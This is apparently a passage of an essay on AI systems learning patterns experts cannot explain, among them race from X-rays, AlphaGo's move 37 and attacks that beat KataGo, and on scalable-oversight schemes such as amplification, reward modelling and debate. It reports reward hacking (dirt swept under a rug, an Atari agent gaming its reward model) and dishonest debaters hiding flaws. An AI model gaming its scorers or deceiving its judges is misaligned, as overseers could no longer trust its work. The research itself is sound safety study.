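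### Whether software can have this autonomy

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a new sensor in a simulation, because the programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each sensor and will include only the parts of the environment that seem relevant. A simulated motherboard would have contained radio waves only if somebody had added them, and the evolved radio would then have been no surprise. They conclude that to evolve a new sensor, a device must be in the physical world and have components that have no fixed role and respond to many kinds of stimulus.

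This argument is convincing for a closed simulation but weaker for software connected to a camera or microphone, because those instruments record a great deal that nobody selected. Bird and colleagues were more cautious in their later article, calling it undecided and controversial whether pure computation can create new elementary signals. Physical devices also have limits. Layzell's search could connect the copper tracks in new ways, but it could not have made an aerial on a board without conductors.

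*Metasensor* (Braccini, 2024) treats the evolution of sensors as a matter of degree. Braccini writes that little work on physical sensors has followed Pask and Thompson, mainly because robots cannot really alter the material their sensors are made of. The paper proposes giving a robot a wide range of general-purpose sensors and letting adaptive software keep reinterpreting their signals before they reach the robot's controller. The design has not yet been tested experimentally, but it would give a machine much of the freedom that interested Cariani without requiring it to grow hardware.

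A neural network that learns features from fixed inputs plausibly has some of the same freedom. It resembles internalized sensing because a rich recording enters the system and training forms detectors for whatever is useful in it. Cariani might not have accepted the comparison. He was thinking of continuous physical media and living nerve cells, and he wrote that a traditional trainable classifier can choose which inputs to attend to but cannot change what those inputs refer to.

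Even partial autonomy can be hard to oversee. Bird and colleagues mention a small research robot, the Khepera, with eight infrared sensors that each give one of 1,024 readings. Together they allow 1,024⁸ combinations, or about 10^24. The designer knows every reading a sensor can give but could never list all the combinations. An overseer can still store the robot's readings and replay them to test what it responds to. A stored record of inputs would not have exposed the radio, because an oscillator is not supposed to have inputs.

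### What designers can reply

The devices were tiny and controlled nothing that mattered. One had ten transistors and another used 100 cells. This limits what they show about danger, but it makes the failure to explain them more striking. Bird and Di Paolo cite the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's observation that building something with complex behaviour is much easier than working out how it produces that behaviour.

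These circuits were also brittle. A circuit that relies on one chip, one temperature or one soldering iron will fail when that changes, so designers should be able to expose the dependence by varying the test conditions. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would favour circuits that work on all of them. He admitted that this might not work, since no test can cover every combination of conditions. Varied testing would also not remove a dependence on something present in every test, such as the radio waves in a laboratory full of computers.

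Researchers explained part of what they found. They traced the radio signals to nearby computers and identified the oscilloscope's role. Bird and Layzell report that further analysis of Thompson's chip pointed to a subtle electrical property, possibly stray capacitance, that changed internal delays according to the input's frequency. In each case, somebody first had to notice something odd. Researchers investigated the radio circuits because the output looked wrong on an oscilloscope, and they would have had less reason to look if the stray signal had been strong and steady.

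Designers can also avoid the problem by using the conventional method, which Thompson describes as dividing a system into parts that people can understand separately and restricting how the parts affect each other. Bird and Layzell accept that such constraints make an evolved circuit more transparent but rule out whatever benefits unconventional designs might offer, including new sensors. The electronics industry has largely kept to conventional design. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* looked back at Thompson's work some 25 years later, and its author knew of no mainstream use for evolvable hardware.

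## What neural networks learned to see and play that experts could not explain, 2012–2025

Unlike Gordon Pask's dish and Paul Layzell's motherboard, which acquired new inputs, the neural networks that came to dominate AI research after 2012 mostly have fixed inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and learn which combinations of them matter. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained such a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet competition, the right label was missing from the five best guesses of a version of this network for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The network had learned for itself which features to look for, a step that Arthur Samuel had never managed to automate. Researchers soon found that such networks could detect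 things in images that specialists could not see.

### Reading race from X-rays

Radiologists widely assumed that a scan does not reveal a patient's race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) tested this on nine collections of images. The three largest together held chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients, and the others held chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. The researchers trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social rather than biological category. They compared Black and White patients, and also Asian patients where there were enough of them.

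They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, this is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient from another group. Guessing produces an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation produces 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. Their AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

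A network could predict race from an image by recognising something ordinary that differs between groups, such as body weight. Gichoya and colleagues therefore checked how well such traits predict race on their own, and whether the networks still worked without the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears.

| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
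| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas dimmed | 0.94–0.96 |

None of the ordinary facts was nearly as predictive as the images. The mix of diseases may still contribute, because a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75.

The researchers then degraded the images. One filter removed the coarse structure, such as the outline of the lungs, and left only fine texture. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the filtered images were X-rays, but networks trained on them still predicted race well. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance. Blurring the images lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72. When the team cut each X-ray into nine squares, most squares were almost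 as informative on their own as the whole picture.

A signal this strong can still be invisible if it is spread thinly across many pixels. If each pixel is brighter in one group by an average of a tenth of a standard deviation, a single pixel gives an AUC of only about 0.53, and no eye would notice the difference. If 1,000 such pixels vary independently, their average separates the groups about 32 times as well (the square root of 1,000), and the AUC rises to about 0.99. Real pixels are not independent, so the gain is smaller, but the example shows why a search for a single telltale spot may find nothing.

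### What a radiologist could not catch

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, warned that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images would not be able to tell. It concluded that "human oversight of AI models is of limited use" for recognising and reducing this problem.

That is true of a radiologist who reviews one image at a time without knowing the patient's race, but not of a hospital that keeps records. An auditor can compare error rates between groups without understanding how the network tells them apart, and Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits. The auditor needs information that is not in the image, and somebody has to think of the category beforehand. Hospitals already have reasons to compare results by race, sex and age, but they would have no reason to check for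 a grouping that only the network had found.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether networks learn to encode race when trained for other tasks. They trained one network to detect disease and another to recognise the same patient in different X-rays. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict race from the features it had already learned. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86 for the disease detector and 0.83 for the patient recogniser.

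This test shows that information about race is present in the network, but not that the disease detector uses it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) stress this difference in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, citing work by Glocker and colleagues in which disease detectors encoded race about as much as a network trained only on ordinary photographs. If so, learning to diagnose disease had added little or no information about race. Gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups also tended to disappear once researchers accounted for age, sex and the distribution of diseases.

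Other researchers did find signs that networks use demographic information. *Drop the shortcuts*, a 2024 study, found that networks can use demographic features as shortcuts when they label medical images, which can make them less accurate for some groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a 2025 study using five international collections of chest X-rays, found that a leading model missed disease more often in Black and female patients, with larger gaps between groups than certified radiologists had. The results differ by model and method, so evidence that one system ignores race is weak evidence that another does. The question matters in practice because the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT.

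### Signals from the hospital

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that differences in how hospitals take X-rays could explain their results, because two of their datasets each came from places where all patients presumably went through the same process. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that such differences, including the patient's position, do matter. Staff usually take the X-ray from back to front if the patient can stand, and from front to back, often in bed, if the patient is too ill to. If patients of one race are more often too ill to stand, the view carries some information about race. Lotter also found that correcting for these technical factors reduced the AI's tendency to miss disease in underserved groups.

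Other studies also suggest that the networks had not discovered a universal bodily sign of race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, even across institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, carried over poorly, and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups. *Lost in Translation* (2026) applied classifiers trained on American chest X-rays to those from other countries. The sex and age classifiers worked well, but the race classifiers produced proportions far from those in national censuses.

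These replies weaken the idea that X-rays contain a racial trait that doctors have overlooked, but they do not remove the problem for the overseer. A radiologist who cannot see race in an image may also fail to see the combination of camera settings and hospital habits that stands in for it. Layzell's circuits had also picked up an incidental signal, the radio waves from the laboratory's computers.

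Knowing part of the cause makes remedies possible. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the area around the lungs and trained a disease detector on the result. On images from another hospital system, the AUC for predicting race from the detector fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while diagnostic accuracy hardly changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. On new images from the original hospital, cropping did not reduce the race signal. Their uncropped detector already revealed much less about race than the one Banerjee and colleagues tested, although the two tests are not directly comparable. Sutariya and Petersen attribute its weak race signal partly to precautions from earlier research, such as using only frontal views.

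### The sex of an eye

An earlier and less contentious example comes from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network could tell male from female retinas with an AUC of 0.97. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* states that ophthalmologists cannot do this better than chance, and reports success at the same task with a small training set from patients with diabetic eye disease.

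Later studies confirmed that networks can predict sex from retinal photographs, but did not always match the accuracy first reported. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network with software that requires no programming. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that this network was correct on 86.5 percent of images from the original source and 78.6 percent of images from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, tested a more varied group of patients and reached an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans.

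Researchers have partly identified what the networks respond to. Korot's team found that the fovea, which provides sharp central vision, was important to the predictions, while Munk's team pointed to the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In 2020, Yamashita and colleagues proposed features of retinal photographs that people could use to determine sex. In a letter named after that paper, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote that the findings intrigued them. Listing such features is a step towards teaching people to see them, but it does not show that a clinician can learn to see them at a glance.

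Anyone can check the network's answer against the sex listed in the patient's medical record, but specialists cannot explain how the network infers it from the retina. Oversight would be harder if a network used equally obscure signs to predict a heart attack within five years, because a doctor would have to act on the prediction long before anyone could check it.

### Patterns that are real but invisible

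Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers routinely use patterns that people do not see, so these cases may not be peculiar to medicine. Changes too small for the eye to notice can make a network misclassify a picture, as Wheeler described in a network for recognising cars. The paper started from such errors, which many researchers had regarded as meaningless.

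The team altered a set of training photographs in this way. A picture of a dog, changed so that one network classified it as a cat, now carried the label "cat". To a person, most of the labels looked wrong. The team then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The tiny changes must have contained patterns that really do distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, because the new network learned to classify photographs from them. On a standard set of photographs in ten categories, it was right 63.3 percent of the time, where guessing gives 10 percent. In a stricter version, the team always relabelled a category as the next one on the list, so that every dog got the same wrong label. Anything a person could recognise in the pictures now pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7 percent right, against 95.3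 percent for one trained on the original photographs.

This does not explain every such error. Nakkiran (2019), in a published reply, constructed misleading changes that taught a new network nothing about the correct categories, and so behaved like plain bugs. The original result requires only that some of the patterns be real. It does not establish whether those patterns belong to the animals or to the way people photograph them, as with the view positions in X-rays. Either way, an explanation that mentions only ears and whiskers would leave out part of what the network uses.

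### Self-play and move 37

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, but a game program can learn without anyone judging its moves, because the rules determine who has won. In self-play, the program plays against copies of itself and becomes more likely to make the choices that led to victory. Samuel had used this method in the 1950s to adjust the weights of features he had named. DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, applied it to neural networks that formed their own features.

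Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described the method in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. One network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. It then played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to win more often. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a position. During a game, the program used both networks to explore possible continuations, concentrating on the most promising.

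In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, against convention, and some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. Cade Metz (2016) reported in the *Wired* article *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* that the program had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play the move.

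The developers could therefore look up that AlphaGo rated the move as unlikely for a human but still expected the move to help it win. Neither estimate showed why the move was good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, point out that superhuman play can come from sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, or knowledge that people do not have. One surprising move is not enough to tell which of these explains AlphaGo's play.

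### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned entirely by playing against itself, without data from human games. Much of what it learned was nonetheless familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the activity of its network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts it had learned that human players did not already know.

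The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as another list, v. Multiplying z and v entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Much of the later work on reading language models' internal states uses similar methods.

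To find v without knowing the concept in advance, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rated lower. They looked for the simplest v that scored higher along the preferred line:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred line, z⁻ from the weaker one, and d is the number of entries. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum pushes most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The problem is convex, so a computer cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. As written, the formula allows v to be all zeros, so a working version must also require some minimum difference between the two lines.

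Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, (3, 1) for the preferred line and (1, 2) for the weaker one, and the preferred line had to score at least 1 higher. The condition is then 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is v = (0.5, 0), which uses only the first number. The researchers concentrated on a layer with 16,384 numbers and compared the preferred line with several weaker ones to rule out accidental solutions.

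The researchers chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training picked different moves, since ideas learned late were more likely to be advanced. The search produced many candidates, which they put through two filters.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. This version had to choose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirement for a suitable student removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

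To test whether each concept was new, the researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games. They derived a set of basic patterns from each collection and tried to rebuild the concept by combining them. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it more accurately than the grandmasters' did, however many patterns they allowed. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

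The novelty test is indirect. It checks whether a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than the sampled human games, using AlphaZero's own network to represent both. A pattern could pass even if some player had already thought of it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

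| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward to attack a knight, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened the opposing king, and in one continuation AlphaZero could give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but Schut and colleagues think that giving up the queen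 for a slow, long-term advantage was potentially new. The grandmaster, who called the bishop move "clever" because it provoked the pawn advance, went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The players solved different puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's moves, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves on unrelated puzzles, so the results don't show whether the players learned particular concepts or just became more willing to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely in players who routinely look for unusual ideas.

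Players sometimes failed to learn a concept. In a 2023 version of the paper, Schut and colleagues describe a player who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle but missed its move in a related puzzle after studying the concept, which involved valuing space over material. They also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

The result is encouraging for oversight because people can acquire some of what a machine has learned, even when nobody can put it into words, and the researchers admit that their own descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. However, AlphaZero's own choices served as the correct answers. Strong players can test those choices by playing the position out, because chess has fixed rules and a clear result. A doctor who learned from a medical network in the same way, without such a test, might learn its mistakes along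 with its discoveries.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Experts who cannot follow a machine's best moves may overestimate how much it knows. Self-play had made KataGo, a freely available Go program, far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played ordinary Go badly but won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

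In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lets its opponent build a group that closes into a ring, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo failed to recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

People could copy the method. One of the researchers, a Go expert whom the *Financial Times* described in 2023 as one level below the top amateur ranking, beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another leading program, without help from a computer during the games. Both programs were examining 100,000 positions per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally lose. He also won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on a popular Go server, and beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

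KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the weakness remained. A retrained attacker won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version by making the same kind of ring with a different shape inside. After the developer added examples of that attack, the researchers found another attack, with a larger and more oblong ring, that beat the May 2024 version. The differences between these shapes matter little to good play, and a human player can easily handle all of them.

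Years of games against strong opponents had not exposed the fault in KataGo. If knowledge is information that a system uses reliably, KataGo's knowledge of how to keep its groups alive covered only the positions that normal play produces. Its overseers had taken its results as evidence of broader knowledge. They discovered their mistake by deliberately searching for failures, and they needed another machine to do it.

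### When good performance requires a model of the world

No one could tell from KataGo's record how far its understanding extended. Two mathematical results describe conditions under which an agent's performance can show this. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent keeps choosing well when its surroundings change, its choices must contain a causal model of those surroundings. A causal model describes which things influence which, and how strongly.

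The idea behind the proof works for an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying it is worth +1 in rain and −1 in dry weather, so the agent should carry it when the chance of rain is above one half. An observer does not know the normal chance of rain, p. The observer imagines a change in which somebody forces it to rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of rain is now:

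q + (1 − q)p

The observer raises q until the agent switches to carrying the umbrella. If that happens at q = 0.375, the expression must equal one half, and solving it gives p = 0.2, the chance of rain that the agent acts on. By forcing other conditions, such as cloud cover, the observer can work out which of them influence the weather.

Richens and Everitt showed that if an agent chooses optimally under all such changes, its choices determine the whole causal model of whatever affects its payoff. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the model is approximate, and for small shortfalls the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, that no single choice is best in all conditions, and that the choice cannot influence the other things that determine the payoff, as carrying an umbrella does not influence the rain. The result holds for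 almost all environments, with exceptions only where the numbers happen to balance exactly.

The last assumption about choices excludes an agent that changes its surroundings step by step. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) addressed such agents in *General agents contain world models* by varying the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. An observer might ask an agent to press a button 50 times and see a lamp light up either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. If each press lights the lamp with probability 0.3, the lamp will light about 15 times, so as k increases, a capable agent will switch from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is near 15. The observer can estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches.

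For an action that leads to a particular outcome with probability p, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most:

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of successive sub-goals in any goal the agent can handle, and δ is the agent's worst shortfall, so δ = 0.1 means it always achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate. If p is 0.5 and the agent never falls short, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error is still at most 0.10 for n = 101. The theorem gives no such guarantee for agents that consider only the immediate result of an action.

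The proof requires an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and the rules must never change. Many real tasks meet none of these conditions. The agent must also do reasonably well at every goal in the set, not just on average. KataGo pursues one goal and fails badly in certain positions, so it is not a counterexample. But it shows that a system can be superhuman by ordinary measures without meeting the theorem's condition.

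Both results concern what an observer can infer from behaviour. They don't establish where a network stores its model, whether the model is a separate part of the network, or whether people could understand it. They also don't imply that the model contains anything people don't already know. For example, an agent that can run a simple factory must have a model of the factory, but the factory's manager has one too.

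The theorems give some grounds for optimism, since they show that overseers can recover a sufficiently capable agent's predictions by giving it goals and watching what it does. But the overseers have to describe the states and outcomes in advance. This is much harder for a network that identifies race from the texture of an X-ray than for a lamp and a button, because nobody has a name for the features the network uses.

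## Proposals for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, 2016–2026

Overseers who cannot say what a network has learned may still be able to judge what it produces, if they have enough time and help. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system when thorough evaluation takes too long to do for every training example. They illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, its designers would reward the robot according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Because that takes too long, they use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained this way might sweep the dirt under a rug.

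"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mainly suggested giving a cleaning robot the score from a careful human evaluation on a small fraction of its attempts and letting it learn which easily observed signals predict that score. Hiding dirt would then no longer help the robot, because it would make those signals less reliable predictors of the score. As a first experiment, the paper proposed rewarding a simple agent on a random 10 percent of its attempts and testing whether it learned nearly as fast as with full supervision.

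This approach assumes that people judge correctly when they take the time. Later work dropped that assumption. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that with a sufficiently intelligent system, the problem becomes safety rather than human effort, because people could not tell whether the system was deceiving them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a 2022 paper on scalable oversight by Bowman and colleagues, and adds that people can give poor feedback on hard tasks even with perfect information and plenty of time. *AI Alignment* (2023) treats the cost of evaluation and the complexity of what is evaluated as separate difficulties. Carefully inspecting a small sample reduces the cost, but the system still learns any mistakes the inspectors make.

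In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three schemes for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. All three use other AI systems to help the human supervisors.

### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, started from the observation that a person who cannot answer a question may still know how to divide it up. Somebody comparing two designs for a city's transit system could ask separately about costs, risks and usefulness, and then split the question of usefulness into questions about particular routes and groups of passengers. Their method, iterated amplification, works as follows:

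1. A person receives a hard question and writes a simpler subquestion.
2. A copy of an AI assistant answers it. The person asks further subquestions and combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
3. Developers train the assistant to produce that answer directly.
4. The improved assistant answers the subquestions in the next round.

The assistant's replies are random at first, so it can only learn answers that the person can work out alone. Once it has learned those, the person can use its replies to answer slightly harder questions, and the assistant learns those answers too. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

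Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five kinds of puzzle, with a simple program in place of the person. In one puzzle, the assistant received a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new place, and had to work out where an item would be after many moves. To find its place after 40 moves, the program asked where it would be after 20, and then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. Nobody gave the assistant the correct answers to the long questions, but it learned almost as fast as a network trained on them. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, whereas the other network needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

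The result shows that the training process can work without an outside source of correct answers. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that people can split up real problems, because a fixed rule could split every puzzle. The finished assistant also answers in one go, generally by a different method from the one used to split the questions. The person has therefore supervised the answers it learned from but not the reasoning it uses, so part of the knowledge gap remains.

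### Recursive reward modelling

Amplification trains a system to copy answers that a person and several assistants have put together. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) instead proposed using reinforcement learning to train a system to earn high scores from a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's feedback how to score results. When people can't judge the results themselves, systems trained earlier on easier tasks help them.

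Suppose developers want to train an AI system to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so one helper system summarises the plot, another checks the grammar and a third assesses how well the prose flows. A person uses their reports to score the novel, and the scores are used to train the writing system. People train the helpers in the same way, because each does a job simple enough for a person to judge. The writing system could later help people judge something harder.

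Training a system on scores lets it make discoveries such as AlphaGo's move 37, but also lets it exploit errors in the scoring. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which an agent learned to play Atari video games from a reward model that no longer received human feedback. The reward model's score kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed.

The scheme relies on work being easier to judge than to do. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, since judging a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question, so they suggest also asking for an explanation. The helpers must also cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the novel copies an existing book, the score does not discourage copying.

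Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one generation of helpers to the next. A small difference in how errors spread would have a large effect. If the first helpers miss 2 percent of faults and each generation misses one and a half times as many as the last, the fifth generation after them misses about 15 percent. If each generation instead misses half as many as the last, the fifth misses about 0.06 percent. They suggest using several agents at once, or training some to look for mistakes, but they had no experiment to show whether errors would grow or shrink.

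### Debate and the sum of 1,024 numbers

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having AI systems check each other by competing in a zero-sum debate. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most useful true information. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

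Suppose a debater claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 5,007, when the true sum is 5,000. The judge has no time to add up the list. The rules require the debater to state the sum of each half, and the judge checks that the two add up to 5,007. If the halves really sum to 2,600 and 2,400, the debater might claim 2,600 and 2,407. The opponent, which has done the addition, says the second sum is false, and the debater must split that half in the same way.

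Each choice by the opponent halves the disputed part of the list, so ten choices reduce it from 1,024 numbers to one. The debater is then committed to a claim about a single entry, perhaps that it is 12. The judge checks that entry, sees a 5 and awards the debate to the opponent.

If the debater's total is false, at least one half-sum is false at every step, because two true half-sums cannot add up to a false total. The opponent can always choose a false half, so spreading the error across both halves does not help the debater. If the original total is true and the debater answers honestly, the opponent loses whichever halves it picks. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, rather than doing 1,023 additions. A list of about a million numbers would take only 20 rounds. A judge who instead checked one entry at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a single false one.

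Irving and colleagues used the same procedure to settle how many prime numbers there are below a given limit. The judge must be able to see the disputed entry for themselves, and the opponent must know which half is false, which is easy for a sum but not for every argument.

### What a judge with little time can decide

To find out how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a computer program that can only make quick checks. A check counts as quick if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. The more the debaters can say, the harder the questions such a judge can decide:

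| Who helps the judge | When the answer is "yes" | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge's own calculation says so | P |
| One system | Some statement passes the judge's check | NP |
| Two systems, one statement each | Some statement passes the check whatever the reply | Σ₂P |
| Two systems, with the number of statements growing as a fixed power of the question's length | Some statement has, for every reply, a further statement, and so on, that passes the check | PSPACE |

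PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. A computer can reuse memory, so it might work through an enormous number of cases while storing only the current case and a running total. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

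The proof uses the fact that any question in PSPACE can be rewritten in the form shown in the last row. One debater makes the choices introduced by "some", and the opponent makes those introduced by "every". The first debater has a winning reply to every choice the opponent makes if the answer is "yes", and the opponent does if it is "no". The judge only has to make a quick check at the end, much as a beginner can count the score of a Go game between two masters without being able to find their moves.

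The theorem shows that a judge's lack of time need not limit what they can decide. It assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy, not a prediction about real systems.

### A test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its non-blank pixels, chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. In one version the dishonest debater had to name its false digit at the start. In the other it won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

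| Pixels revealed | Judge correct with random pixels | Judge correct after debate, no false digit named | Judge correct after debate, false digit named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column gives the headline result, but it is not directly comparable with the first because the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, which is easier. However, the researchers counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The middle column is a closer comparison and shows a smaller improvement of 11.5 to 15 percentage points.

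The experiment shows that an honest debater can have an advantage even when its opponent chooses the most misleading evidence available. It does not test persuasion, because the debaters used no language and could not present false pixels. The debaters were also search programs that could try out moves on the judge, which real debaters could not do with a human judge. Other researchers later tested debate with language models and human judges.

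Human judges tend to assess arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and an argument may use concepts they have never met. Irving and colleagues use an example from advanced algebra to show how a judge can still follow such an argument. If both debaters accept that one object is the "left adjoint" of another, that the second object is unique and that left adjoints are unique, the judge can conclude that the first object is unique without knowing what any of this means. Irving and colleagues doubt that this works for informal reasoning, where people use complex concepts in ways that nobody has reduced to rules.

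### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano described another problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with human debaters and judges. According to the text of BlueDot Narrated's audio edition, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the opponent to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no solution and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

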